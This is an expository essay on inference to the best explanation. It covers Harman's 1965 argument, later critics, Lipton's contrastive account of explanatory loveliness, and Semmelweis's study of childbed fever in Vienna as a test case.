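# Inference to the best explanation: Harman's 1965 paper and Lipton's account

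## Harman's argument that generalizing from cases is inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. For example, a driver returns to a parked car, finds glass on the seat and the radio gone, and concludes that a thief broke in. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, named the idea in 1965 and argued that every justified generalization from observed cases is an instance of it. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, gave the fullest account of it in a 1991 book, which he revised in 2004.

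Harman and Lipton were both writing about nondeductive inference, in which the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. When the sky darkens, for example, it is reasonable to expect rain, though the afternoon may stay dry. Two older accounts of such reasoning form the background to Harman's paper. According to one, its basic form is enumerative induction, in which we go from "all observed A's are B's" to "all A's are B's", or at least to the conclusion that the next A will be a B. Someone who has only ever had fresh bread from a certain bakery expects the next loaf to be fresh. According to the other, the hypothetico-deductive model, we start with a hypothesis, deduce a prediction from it, and check the prediction. If the kitchen lamp goes out and we suspect a blown fuse, we predict that the kettle won't work either, and we try it.

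Harman said that "inference to the best explanation" corresponds approximately to "abduction", the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make the fact a matter of course. Harman's definition, as David Walker (2008) notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, includes a comparison with rival hypotheses, which Peirce's formula does not include.

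### What enumerative induction leaves out

In *The Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman (1965) argued that enumerative induction is not a warranted form of inference in its own right. He called an inference "warranted" if one is entitled to make it. He concluded that, depending on how one reads the term, enumerative induction is either sometimes unwarranted or always warranted but only as an uninteresting special case of inference to the best explanation.

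Harman began with inferences that do not look enumerative. A detective puts evidence together and decides that the butler did it. A physicist infers the existence of subatomic particles from experimental data. When we believe a witness, on Harman's analysis, we first infer that he says what he does because he believes it, then that he believes it because he saw it happen. We lose confidence in his testimony when we find another explanation for it, such as that he has a lot to gain if we believe him. We conclude that another person is in pain because pain would explain her behavior better than anything else would.

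The inference to particles is the strongest example. Nobody has repeatedly observed particles alongside such data, so there is no sample to generalize from. The butler example is less clear. Harman conceded that some complicated enumerative induction might cover the detective's reasoning, though he could not see how anyone would fill in the details. He claimed only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think enumerative induction is enough.

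At most, the examples show that we need some other form of nondeductive inference, not which one. The hypothetico-deductive model also covers unobservable particles, since a hypothesis about them can have observable consequences. Walker's reason for preferring explanation is that deducibility is far too easy to achieve. "All badgers feed at night" entails that anything feeding by day is not a badger, so on the simple version of the model, a robin catching flies at noon confirms the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis does not explain the robin's behavior.

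Harman's more ambitious claim was that once we have inference to the best explanation, we do not need enumerative induction as a separate form of inference. He pointed out that people who generalize always know more than the number of cases they have observed, and that good reasoners take everything they know into account. The total evidence sometimes entitles us to generalize and sometimes does not, and Harman thought that inductive logicians had little to offer on how to tell the difference. Some later work supports him. In *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, John Norton (2002) writes that the principal problem of enumerative induction is that it "supplies no intrinsic notion of strength of support". Harman's own answer was that we may infer that all A's are B's when, given all the evidence, this is a better hypothesis than its rivals, such as the hypothesis that someone has rigged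 the sample.

Suppose a buyer at a market takes twenty cherries from a crate, finds them all ripe, and concludes that every cherry in the crate is ripe. If her reasoning is enumerative induction, its only premise is that all the observed cherries were ripe, and how she picked them is irrelevant. If it is inference to the best explanation, it has to explain why all twenty were ripe. The whole crate may be ripe, or the stallholder may have laid ripe fruit over unripe. If she took all twenty from the top layer, both hypotheses explain her sample equally well, and she is not entitled to generalize unless she has some reason to trust the stallholder. If she dug into the corners and down to the bottom, the second hypothesis would require ripe fruit in exactly the places she happened to reach, so the simpler hypothesis that the whole crate is ripe is the better explanation. She finds twenty ripe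 cherries out of twenty in both cases, so the difference between them cannot come from the count.

Harman treated predictions about the next case in the same way. He argued that we compare the hypothesis that the next A will resemble the earlier ones with the hypothesis that it will differ. If we have no reason to rule out a difference, we are not entitled to infer that the next A will resemble the others.

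Harman devoted one sentence to what makes one hypothesis better than another. He presumed that the judgment would rest on considerations such as simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how far it avoids ad hoc assumptions, and he said he would not discuss the problem further. Much of the later criticism starts from this list, particularly from plausibility. If a better explanation is simply a more probable one, it is unclear what explanation adds to the inference. Harman identified another gap in a later paper, *Competition for Evidential Support*. He wrote that accepting a hypothesis as the best explanation requires knowing which other hypotheses compete with it, that competitors need not contradict each other, and that the principles for identifying them are obscure.

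### The argument from knowledge

The second part of the 1965 paper concerns the word "know". Two years earlier, Edmund Gettier had published cases in which a person has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Harman proposed the further condition that a belief reached by inference counts as knowledge only if every lemma, or intermediate conclusion leading to it, is also true.

Harman imagines reading on the department noticeboard that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire will give a paper at Princeton that evening. From this he infers that Hampshire will give a paper somewhere that evening. But the organizers called off the Princeton meeting weeks ago and nobody took the notice down, while Hampshire has accepted an invitation to speak at New York University the same night. Harman's conclusion is true and warranted, but it is not knowledge, because it rests on the false lemma that Hampshire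 will give a paper at Princeton.

Ordinary inferences also depend on lemmas. If a misprint in a reference book has turned a false sentence into a true one, a reader who believes it has a true belief but has not learned the fact from the book. Her inference must therefore depend on a false lemma, that the sentence is there because its author believed it. Similarly, when we see someone touch a hot stove and snatch her hand away, our belief that her hand hurts is knowledge only if the pain made her move it. If something else did, we are right about the pain by luck.

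In both cases the lemma explains what we observed, so it has an obvious place in inference to the best explanation but not in enumerative induction. Kenneth Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, spells out how the enumerative induction would go: the journal printed one claim and it was true, it printed another and that was true, so what it prints now is true. This reasoning does not involve misprints.

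A defender of enumerative induction could reply that the reader combines two generalizations, that printed sentences have mostly matched what their authors believed and that what expert authors believe has mostly been true. The misprint would then make a lemma false. But enumerative induction does not require the reader to use both generalizations, because the direct correlation between print and truth yields the same conclusion. Harman complained that the enumerative description makes the lemmas look dispensable when they are not. His complaint seems fair, but it depends on the claim that false lemmas are what destroys knowledge in these cases.

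Harman soon found cases that challenged that claim. In *Thought* (1973) he describes Jill, who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Unknown to her, the leader's associates have denied it on national television, and everyone else has heard them. All of Jill's lemmas appear to be true, yet Harman judged that she does not know. He therefore added that anyone who draws a conclusion must also infer that there is no undermining evidence she lacks. He admitted that he could not say in general which evidence undermines knowledge.

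*Thought* also changed Harman's account of what we infer. The conclusion now has the form "Y because X", which helps the account handle predictions. It was never clear how the 1965 account applied to the prediction that the next loaf will be fresh, since that doesn't explain why the earlier loaves were fresh. In *Thought*, we infer that something we already accept will explain the new case. For example, we infer that sugar's solubility will explain why this sugar dissolves in this tea. The competing explanations are reasons it would not dissolve, such as the tea being ice-cold or already saturated.

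By the end of the discussion, Harman no longer thought of inference as single steps from a few premises. On his new view, an inference revises a person's whole set of beliefs, dropping some and adding others, and aims at the best total explanatory account with the least change. One reason for the change was the lottery paradox. If high probability were enough for inference, we could infer of each ticket that it will lose, and so conclude that no ticket wins. Judging whole accounts prevents this because an account in which every ticket loses conflicts with what we know about the lottery. But Harman said he could not be very precise about what makes an account coherent, so "coherent" remains vague, as "better" was in the 1965 paper.

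### Does a generalization explain its cases?

Harman's reduction of enumerative induction depends on the claim that "all A's are B's" explains why the observed A's were B's. Robert Ennis challenged this claim in 1968, objecting that the fact that all ravens are black is a poor explanation of why the ravens someone happened to see were black. Harman replied the same year that a law does explain the observed correlation. Ruth Weintraub reports the exchange in *Induction and inference to the best explanation* (2012) and quotes Harman's restated thesis that inference to the best explanation can reach any conclusion that enumerative induction warrants. Showing that two methods reach the same conclusions does not show which is more basic, so Harman still needed his earlier point about rigged samples to establish that.

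Carl Hempel's account of explanation supports his answer. On that account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and the circumstances, and "all ravens are black" together with "this is a raven" entails that this is black. Weintraub nevertheless sides with Ennis. Newton's laws help us understand why bodies accelerate towards the earth in a way that merely hearing that it is a law that they do so does not. An account of the ravens' genes might explain their color, but people had good evidence that ravens are black long before anyone knew about genes. If "explanatory" covered every good feature a hypothesis can have, including simplicity and plausibility, the generalization would count as an explanation, but only because the word had lost its ordinary meaning.

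Weintraub nevertheless thinks that Harman's conclusion is right, and she repairs his argument by changing what gets explained. The ripeness of the whole crate explains why the buyer came across no unripe cherries, though not why any particular cherry ripened. Similarly, Weintraub argues, "all ravens are black" explains a fact about us, that we have met only black ravens. Her version does not need a law of nature. If someone draws many balls from an urn and all are red, the hypothesis that all the balls in the urn are red explains the draws, even if no law connects being in the urn with being red.

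This looks like the best available answer to Ennis, but it means that some choices between hypotheses depend on probability rather than explanatory merit. Suppose there are many ravens of other colors, but only the black ones frequent the places we go. That would explain our experience well, and Weintraub says that we reject it because it is less probable. She accepts this consequence because, on her understanding of inference to the best explanation, explanatory merit has to count towards accepting a hypothesis but need not be the only thing that counts. Harman, who had "plausible" on his list from the start, could have said the same.

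### Fumerton's reduction in the opposite direction

Richard Fumerton (1980), in *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation*, agreed with Harman that one form of inference reduces to the other, but argued that inference to the best explanation reduces to enumerative induction. Suppose we find footprints on a beach and conclude that a man walked there recently, because if a man had walked there, there would be such footprints. If we replace the man with Jimmy Carter, or with a cow wearing shoes, the premises are still true and the argument has the same form, but we would not accept the conclusion. According to Fumerton, we accept the original conclusion because of an unstated premise that men produced such footprints in the vast majority of known cases. Adding that premise makes the argument an ordinary enumerative induction. If we also happen to know that Carter is the only man who could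 have been on the beach, we can infer from past footprints that a man walked there and then deduce that the man was Carter.

One might object that this ignores how we weigh rival theories by their simplicity or the range of facts they explain. Fumerton asks in reply why a simpler or wider-ranging theory should be more likely to be true. If experience has taught us that such theories mostly turn out right, we are relying on enumerative induction again. Otherwise we must know it prior to all experience, which he finds implausible. He allows one exception, when one of two otherwise equally probable theories needs an additional uncertain hypothesis to account for new evidence. The rules of probability alone then favor its rival.

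The argument works well for the beach but much less well for subatomic particles. Fumerton suspects, though he says he doesn't really know, that physicists have enumerative evidence for many of the things they cannot see. Where they have none, he is prepared to treat the particles as convenient fictions or to give them up. Someone who is more confident that electrons exist than that any theory of inference is correct will not want to accept this.

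Harman's point about rigged samples also applies to the beach. Past footprints are evidence about these ones only if we have no reason to suspect, say, that a film crew made these with plaster feet. Fumerton would probably reply that we also know about film crews from experience, and that drawing a conclusion from all our evidence means weighing many enumerative inductions against each other. That may be right, but he does not explain how to weigh them, which is what Harman had asked for. Weintraub adds that the argument from track records is inconclusive, because explanatory reasoning could still make use of explanation even if past success were our only reason for trusting it. She also notes that Fumerton never discusses the detective and the butler.

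Her own argument against this kind of reduction, which doesn't depend on the burden of proof, starts from a remark H. H. Price made in 1940 about David Hume. Hume took the typical inference from experience to rest on a constant conjunction, such as every flame so far having come with heat. But our experience is full of gaps. We have all seen many flames from too far away to feel any heat, and a spectator who blinks at the wrong moment sees one billiard ball strike another but misses the second one moving. Enumerative induction requires the premise that all observed A's were observed to be B's, which is false in these cases, yet we still conclude that flames are hot.

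Weintraub considers several ways to defend the premise. We could generalize only about flames that people have been close to, but we believe, without qualification, that flames are hot. We could rely on other people's reports, but hardly anyone reports the temperature of a distant fire. We could dismiss the distant flames as failures to observe, which is correct, but then we need a reason not to count them as exceptions. Her reason is explanatory. Flames are hot and heat dissipates, and together these facts explain why a distant observer feels nothing. The rival idea, that a fire is cooler the further it is from me, does not explain why someone standing closer to the same fire feels more heat than I do.

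She contrasts this with a person who sometimes gets a migraine after eating cheese and sometimes does not. To keep the generalization that cheese always gives them a migraine, they would have to suppose that on the other days they had a headache they did not feel. That hardly makes sense, so those days are real exceptions. We treat the first gap as harmless and the second as a refutation, but enumerative induction gives us no way to tell them apart. This is a better argument for Harman's first step than his own, because it concerns familiar objects and needs no view about electrons. But it does not make our reasoning any safer. Hume objected that induction presupposes the uniformity of nature, and Weintraub points out that inference to the best explanation presupposes, with no better proof, that nature is explicable.

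### Entitlement and actual reasoning

Aizawa separates the two theses of Harman's paper, one about generalization and one about knowledge, from what he calls its "stage-setting" comments. These are the remark about abduction, the sentence on simplicity and other considerations, and the passing claim that scientists infer the existence of atoms in this way. Many later readers took up these comments rather than the theses, and philosophers came to treat inference to the best explanation as an account of how scientists think.

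Harman asked when we are entitled to an inference. He required that we be able to reject rival explanations because a serious rival takes the entitlement away. It does not follow that people consider the rivals when they draw conclusions. Aizawa illustrates this with another set of footprints. The radioactive decay of foot-shaped portions of sand could in principle explain them, but a beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled that out, even unconsciously. Scientists, too, sometimes learn of a rival only when a colleague proposes it, and reply that they should run another experiment. Harman's two arguments do not settle whether people actually reason by comparing explanations, as Lipton came to claim.

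## What Lipton means by the best explanation

Lipton thought that people reason by comparing explanations, in science and in everyday life. In a summary of his account (2000), he distinguished describing inference from justifying it. Describing inference means stating the principles people follow when they weigh evidence. Justifying it means showing that those principles are sound, for instance because they mostly lead to true hypotheses. Lipton's book is mainly an attempt at description, and only a partial one, as Timothy Lyons (2006) notes in his review of the second edition.

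It is not always clear what Lipton was describing. According to *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a critical chapter on his account, he applied it at different times to unconscious habits of mind, the interpretation of experiments and the choice between whole theories. What fits one need not fit the others. Suppe objected that scientific papers lack the structure Lipton's account would suggest. Lipton answered that scientists may argue for a hypothesis without discussing any rival. That seems true, but it means that comparing explanations may take years and involve many people.

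Lipton held that we decide whether a claim is true partly by asking what it would explain. For example, an astronomer finds that the lines in a star's spectrum have shifted towards the red, and infers that the star is moving away from us. The motion explains the shift, and the shift is an essential part of her reason for believing in the motion. This looks circular but is harmless, because the shift is only evidence of the motion and not its cause.

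People sometimes accept no explanation for a set of data, and sometimes accept several compatible ones, as when an investigator blames a fire on both a dropped cigarette and a dry summer. If they always inferred the best explanation, they would accept exactly one. Lipton's full formulation is therefore that we infer the best of the available competing explanations, provided that it is good enough. "Available" limits the choice to hypotheses that someone has thought of. Because the best explanation must also be good enough, a detective with only a weak case against each of three suspects need not conclude that any of them is guilty.

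The proviso also allows for events that have no explanation. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives the example of a radioactive atom. There may be no reason why it decayed at one moment rather than another, even though we can think of potential explanations, hypotheses that would explain the decay if true. Lipton left open how good an explanation must be to count as good enough. Frank Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview*, mentions a further condition, which he credits to Bird, that the best explanation should be significantly better than its nearest rival.

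### Loveliness and likeliness

"Best" could mean either most probable or most illuminating. Lipton called an explanation likely if all the evidence makes it probable, and lovely if it would give us a lot of understanding were it true. For example, one explanation of why opium puts people to sleep is that it has a "dormitive power", which means a power to put people to sleep. This explanation is likely but not lovely, because it is almost certainly true but tells us almost nothing. A conspiracy theory can be lovely but unlikely, since a single secret plot would explain many odd facts if it existed. Walker doubts that conspiracy theories are very lovely, because they usually leave out evidence that does not fit.

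Lipton took the "best" explanation to be the loveliest, meaning the one that would give people the most understanding. He argued that people treat this understanding as a sign that a hypothesis is true. If "best" meant only "likeliest", the account would be nearly empty, because an account of inference has to say what people go by when they judge a hypothesis likely. Scientists do infer the hypothesis they judge likeliest, Lipton wrote, much as great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, but saying so doesn't explain how they do it. His claim about loveliness does offer an explanation, and it could turn out to be wrong.

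Harman had not drawn this distinction. His list of criteria included plausibility, and Gijsbers notes that Harman took the best explanation to be the most plausible one. But calling a hypothesis plausible already implies that it is fairly likely.

In Lipton's own account, plausibility comes in earlier, when we narrow the possible explanations to a short list. Someone who finds a puddle on the kitchen floor thinks of the dishwasher and the dog, not of an underground river. Our background beliefs give us this short list, and we then choose the loveliest explanation from it. Lipton argued that explanatory reasoning shapes the short list too, because we acquired many of those beliefs through earlier inferences to the best explanation.

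### Fact and foil

To develop his account of loveliness, Lipton started from the view that we explain an event by giving information about its causes. But every event has countless causes, and most of them are unhelpful. Oxygen is a cause of every house fire, for example, but mentioning it rarely helps explain one. Lipton argued that the cause we need depends on a contrast. We often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and he called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

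Lipton's rule for explaining why P happened rather than Q is the Difference Condition. P is the fact, Q is the foil, and not-Q is the foil's failure to happen. In the wording that Lyons quotes, the explanation must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...".

Suppose that Smith had untreated syphilis and has paresis, a form of partial paralysis, while Jones never had syphilis and does not have paresis. If we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, P is Smith's having it and Q is Jones's having it. Smith's syphilis is a cause of P, and there was no corresponding case of syphilis in Jones, so Smith's syphilis explains the contrast. It doesn't explain why Smith rather than Doe has paresis, if Doe also had untreated syphilis but did not develop paresis. Smith's syphilis is still a cause of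 his paresis, but the corresponding event, Doe's syphilis, also occurred. The condition therefore fails, and we have to look for another difference between the two men, perhaps in how long each had syphilis.

The same true statement about Smith's syphilis thus explains one contrast well but does not explain the other. The rule includes the word "corresponding" because Jones could not have had Smith's own infection, but it does not define when two events correspond, so applying it takes some judgment.

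Lipton granted that the condition does not cover every explanation, and that there is more to a good explanation than satisfying it. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* adds that some experiments raise questions of a different form. When the physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley applied the same change of voltage to a nerve fiber in seawater and in a sodium-free solution, the current at first flowed inward in the seawater and outward in the other solution. A foil is something that did not happen, and both of these events happened, so neither can be a foil. We could ask instead why there was an inward current in the seawater and no inward current in the other solution, and the sodium would then satisfy Lipton's condition. But we could have asked the same question if no current had flowed without sodium, so the question leaves out the fact that the current reversed.

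### From lovely to likely

Lipton accepted that his account faces three challenges. He had to identify the virtues that make an explanation lovely. He had to show that people mostly judge lovely explanations to be likely. And he had to show that loveliness guides those judgments, since the two might go together for some other reason.

Besides contrast, Lipton listed scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as candidate explanatory virtues. A better explanation covers more kinds of phenomena, explains them more exactly, gives more detail about how the cause works, brings together things that seemed unrelated, or simplifies our picture of the world. He admitted that no analysis of unification or simplicity is uncontroversial. Some philosophers doubt that simplicity is a property of hypotheses at all, since the same hypothesis can look simple in one formulation and complicated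 in another.

Lipton was more optimistic about matching, the claim that lovelier explanations, those that would provide more understanding if true, also tend to be likelier. He noted that hypotheses that explain many things precisely tend to be well supported. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" looks like a counterexample, since it is very likely but not at all lovely. Lipton replied that it does not compete with a chemical explanation of how opium works, so a scientist can accept both.

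But the more closely an explanation's loveliness matches how likely we judge it to be, the easier it is for a critic to say that something else guides our judgment. For instance, precise predictions are improbable in advance, and the rules of probability alone imply that they lend more support when they come true. Lipton answered that rival accounts of inference fail in many cases that his own handles. He also argued that the match itself needs explaining. Selecting hypotheses for their loveliness would explain why the ones people think likeliest are also the ones that would give them the most understanding, just as natural selection explains why organisms suit their environments. He thought this met the challenge unless his critics could explain the match better.

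In 1995 Eric Barnes offered another explanation of why loveliness and likeliness go together, which Walker discusses at length. Barnes thinks we judge both by our general picture of what causes what. Suppose Harry has hit one dog, Fido, rather than another, Bozo. Perhaps Fido had bitten him and Bozo had not, or perhaps Fido reminded him of a dog he had as a child. The bite seems the lovelier and likelier explanation, because we know that people lash out when hurt. Barnes then fills in the other story. The childhood dog made friends with Harry's worst enemy, Harry suppressed his anger for years, and the sight of Fido brought it back. Now both stories show how the cause led to the blow, and Barnes thinks they are equally lovely. We still find the bite likelier, because we know of many people who have lashed out in pain and hardly any with a history like Harry's.

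Walker replies that the bite is still lovelier, because a more familiar mechanism gives us more understanding, and our background beliefs determine what is familiar. This keeps loveliness matched with likeliness. But Lipton defined loveliness as the understanding an explanation would give if it were true, and if Harry had brooded over his dog for years, that would explain the blow perfectly well. If familiarity counts towards loveliness, so does our evidence about which causes are common, and it is hard to see what loveliness then adds to likeliness.

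### Precision and probability

Gijsbers goes further than Barnes and argues that none of the virtues on Lipton's list raises both loveliness and probability. His clearest case is precision. Suppose a man is carrying a bunch of red roses. One explanation is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. A longer explanation adds that he bought theater tickets for *Medea*, remembered that she loathes Euripides, could not get a refund, and spent his last few euros on the cheapest flowers in the shop. The longer explanation is lovelier because it explains why he has roses rather than a gold ring or an expensive bouquet. But it cannot be more probable than the short one, because the short one is true whenever the longer one is.

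Gijsbers makes the same point about scope: Newton's laws are more likely to hold in the attic than in both the attic and the basement. He also denies that scope makes an explanation lovelier. If bricks fell upwards in his basement and nowhere else, a reversed law of gravity that held only there would explain a rising brick as well as the usual law explains a falling one. As for mechanism, a story about seven rusty screws in the wing explains more about how a plane crashed than the claim that a terrorist leader wanted it to crash. We would need crash statistics to know which is more likely.

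A defender of Lipton can reply that the two stories about the roses do not compete. The long one contains the short one, so we don't have to choose between them, just as we don't have to choose between opium's dormitive power and its chemistry. When explanations do compete, the more precise one may well be the more probable. Suppose one doctor blames a patient's rash on something she ate and another blames the new detergent she used on her shirts. The second hypothesis is more specific, but it is also more probable once the doctors notice that the rash follows the line of her collar. Walker adds that the virtues can be a good guide as a group even if one of them is sometimes misleading.

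This reply does not work against another of Gijsbers's examples, which he adapts from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Two people gather mushrooms, cook and eat them, and are violently ill a few hours later. We conclude that the mushrooms were poisonous. But if CIA agents had poisoned the wine they drank after their walk, that would explain the illness just as well. These explanations do compete, and they seem equally lovely, yet the first is far likelier. Lipton could say that our background beliefs keep the CIA off the short list. That is probably right, but then loveliness plays no part in this choice, except insofar as it helped us form those beliefs. To show that loveliness guides inference, Lipton needs cases where people prefer a hypothesis because it is lovelier and the evidence would not have led them to it anyway.

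### Why should the loveliest explanation be true?

Even if people infer the loveliest explanation, they may be wrong to do so. Lipton called this worry Voltaire's objection, after the author who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Barnes had argued that unified, mechanical explanations give us understanding only if the world is unified and mechanical. Lipton replied that a chaotic world would be harder to understand. He may be right, but his reply gives no reason to think our own world is orderly.

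Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science need not aim at the truth about unobservable things, raised a more specific objection in 1989. We can compare only the explanations we have thought of, so our choice may be "the best of a bad lot". In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén imagines someone who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall and finds some cheese missing. He can think only of an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and a cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, but he should not believe it, because he has not considered that there might be a mouse.

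Lipton adds the proviso that the best explanation must be good enough, but this is useful only if we can tell how good an explanation is in itself. Van Fraassen's argument implies that we can only tell how it compares with others. In *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), Lipton set out the argument as two premises. The first is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of, but can do no more than rank them. The second is that they have no reason to suppose that a true theory is among them. Believing the top theory would then be like believing that Jones will win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain. Ranking is also not enough in practice. Before giving a patient a drug with serious side effects, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to work, not only that it is more likely to work than other drugs.

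Lipton suggested that scientists could compare a theory with its denial, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén objects that a denial usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and an empty jewelry box, the hypothesis that there was a burglary explains what you see, and the hypothesis that there was no burglary does not. The burglary hypothesis would therefore be the better explanation automatically, and so would any other explanation compared with its denial.

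Lipton's more important reply concerns the background theories that scientists use to rank new ones. Scientists already accept these theories, and use them to understand their instruments and to judge how the data bear on a hypothesis. They can rank new theories reliably only if most of the background theories are at least roughly true, because otherwise they would often rank false theories above true ones. But scientists arrived at the background theories in the same way, by thinking of hypotheses and ranking them, so they must often have thought of hypotheses that were roughly true. Lipton concluded that van Fraassen's premises contradict each other, because anyone who grants that scientists are reliable at ranking theories must also grant that they are good at thinking of true ones.

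Dellsén answers that the argument uses "reliable" in two senses. If reliable scientists are those who rank theories in line with their evidence, van Fraassen can agree that scientists are reliable, but they could be so with a false background, because evidence can be misleading. If reliable scientists are those who rank the theory closest to the truth first, they would need a largely true background, but van Fraassen has no reason to grant that scientists can do this. Geologists long preferred the theory that continents stay in place to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and Dellsén thinks that the evidence arguably supported their preference until the 1950s or 1960s.

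This distinction seems to defeat the charge of contradiction. Lipton's reply still works against a critic who accepts that scientists' rankings generally bring them closer to the truth, since that critic cannot also say that the resulting theories may be far from it. Cabrera points out that a critic's doubts about the whole background would apply to every account of scientific inference. A mostly sound background can also mislead in a particular case. Physicists resisted Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light is in some sense made of particles for about twenty years, because they thought only waves could explain refraction and interference.

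But as Walker observes, even if Lipton's reply shows that scientists tend to think of true theories, it does not explain how looking for lovely theories helps them do so. Lipton also acknowledged that he had not refuted van Fraassen's own position, that we should believe only what our theories imply about observable things.

Lipton also did not claim to have solved Hume's problem, that we cannot show induction to be reliable without assuming that it is. He conceded that this problem applies to inference to the best explanation as much as to enumerative induction. Hilary Putnam argued that a scientific theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory were false, so the theory's truth is the best explanation of its success. But this argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, and Lipton thought the charge of circularity had considerable force. He did not think loveliness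 put his account in a worse position than its rivals. It is mysterious why the loveliest explanations should tend to be true, but if Hume is right, it is equally mysterious why any other way of reasoning beyond our observations should work.

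## Childbed fever in Vienna: a test of Lipton's description

Lipton's main evidence that scientists reason in this way is Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever, an infection that can follow birth. Between 1846 and 1849 Semmelweis, a Hungarian-born doctor, tried to find out why so many women at the Vienna maternity hospital were dying of it. Carl Hempel had used the investigation in 1966 to illustrate the hypothetico-deductive model. Lipton retold it to show that inference to the best explanation describes Semmelweis's reasoning better.

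The hospital had two clinics. From 1840, doctors and medical students trained in one and midwives in the other. From 1841 to 1846, an average of 9.92% of patients died in the doctors' clinic and 3.88% in the midwives' clinic, according to the averages from Semmelweis's tables in Alexander Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* (2010).

The two groups of women were fairly comparable. According to the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth*, the hospital assigned patients to the clinics on alternate days, without selecting cases for either. But women knew the reputation of the doctors' clinic and tried to arrive on the other clinic's days. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, suspect that the healthier women succeeded more often. On the other hand, in the worst months the doctors' clinic sent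 many sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it.

Stang and colleagues corrected discrepancies in the published figures and recalculated the death rates for the doctors' clinic. Semmelweis made everyone there wash their hands in a chlorine solution from mid-May 1847.

| Period | Women admitted | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
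| November 1846 – March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing under Semmelweis, the death rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

### The hypotheses

Many doctors blamed "epidemic influences", vaguely defined changes in the atmosphere that could affect a whole region. These should have affected both clinics equally. That argument was not conclusive, because Eduard Lumpe, who had also worked at the hospital, thought that epidemic influences combined with bad air in particular places. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, describes a further argument. Semmelweis printed a table showing that every month had low death rates in some years and high ones in others. The January rate, for example, was 20.84% in 1842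 and 3.21% in 1847.

The rate still varied by season. Stang and colleagues estimate that it was twice as high at its mid-December peak as at its lowest point. Semmelweis attributed this to the students, who were fewer in summer and who in winter practiced on corpses before the afternoon ward round instead of after it. Bird points out that winters were also worse in hospitals without students.

Overcrowding could not explain the difference either, since the midwives' clinic was more crowded. Semmelweis also checked whether deaths in the doctors' clinic rose and fell with crowding, using the number of births as his measure. The busiest month was January 1846, with 336 births and a death rate of 13.39%. Of the 76 months he examined, 24 had fewer births than January 1846 but a higher death rate. He devoted ten tables to this, which several later editors cut as redundant.

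Another suggestion was that medical students examined the women too roughly. Semmelweis replied that birth does far more injury than any examination, and that the midwives were hardly gentler than the students. Bird adds that Semmelweis excluded foreign students, whom he thought the roughest, but this had no effect.

One hypothesis was that a priest frightened the women into illness by ringing a bell as he walked through the doctors' clinic on his way to dying patients. Semmelweis had him take another route without the bell, but the deaths continued. They also continued when women in the doctors' clinic gave birth on their sides, as women in the midwives' clinic did. The building did not explain the deaths either. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translate a report by Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, that the authorities had once made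 the two clinics exchange wards. Women in the doctors' clinic kept dying in its new rooms.

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same changes as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to their patients. Student midwives did not attend autopsies. The hypothesis also fitted the low death rate of the previous winter, when the assistant in charge, Breit, and his students had rarely done autopsies. Semmelweis, who did them regularly, returned to the post on March 20, and in April the death rate rose to 18.3%. He then had doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

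That October the staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, and eleven of the twelve women they examined after her developed the fever. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from living patients could cause it too.

### Lipton's reading and Hempel's

Lipton treats each step as an attempt to answer the contrastive question of why women in the doctors' clinic, rather than women in the midwives' clinic, caught the fever. Epidemic influences and overcrowding do not explain this contrast, because they were present in both clinics. The priest was a difference between the clinics, but the death rate stayed the same without him. Cadaveric matter explains the contrast, and also explains why women in the doctors' clinic caught the fever before the disinfection rather than after it.

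On Hempel's model, a hypothesis fails when it entails a prediction that turns out to be false. But nobody thought bad air or crowding was enough to cause the fever on its own. A doctor who blamed crowding could add that it harmed only women who were already in poor health. His hypothesis would then not entail that the two clinics had equal death rates, so the unequal rates would not refute it. Semmelweis still rejected the hypothesis, and Lipton can account for this because crowding does not explain why the rates differed.

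Like Walker, Lipton thought the model lets almost anything count as support. For example, "the priest causes the fever" entails "either the priest causes the fever or the sun will rise tomorrow". When the sun rises, the prediction comes true, so on the simple version of the model the sunrise confirms that the priest causes the fever. It does not, and the priest's influence would not explain the sunrise.

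Bird thinks the argument about crowding works only if the question is why anyone gets childbed fever. If the question is why the clinics differed, the evidence contradicts the hypothesis that crowding was the reason. This narrows Lipton's advantage over Hempel, although Bird reaches this conclusion by asking Lipton's contrastive question.

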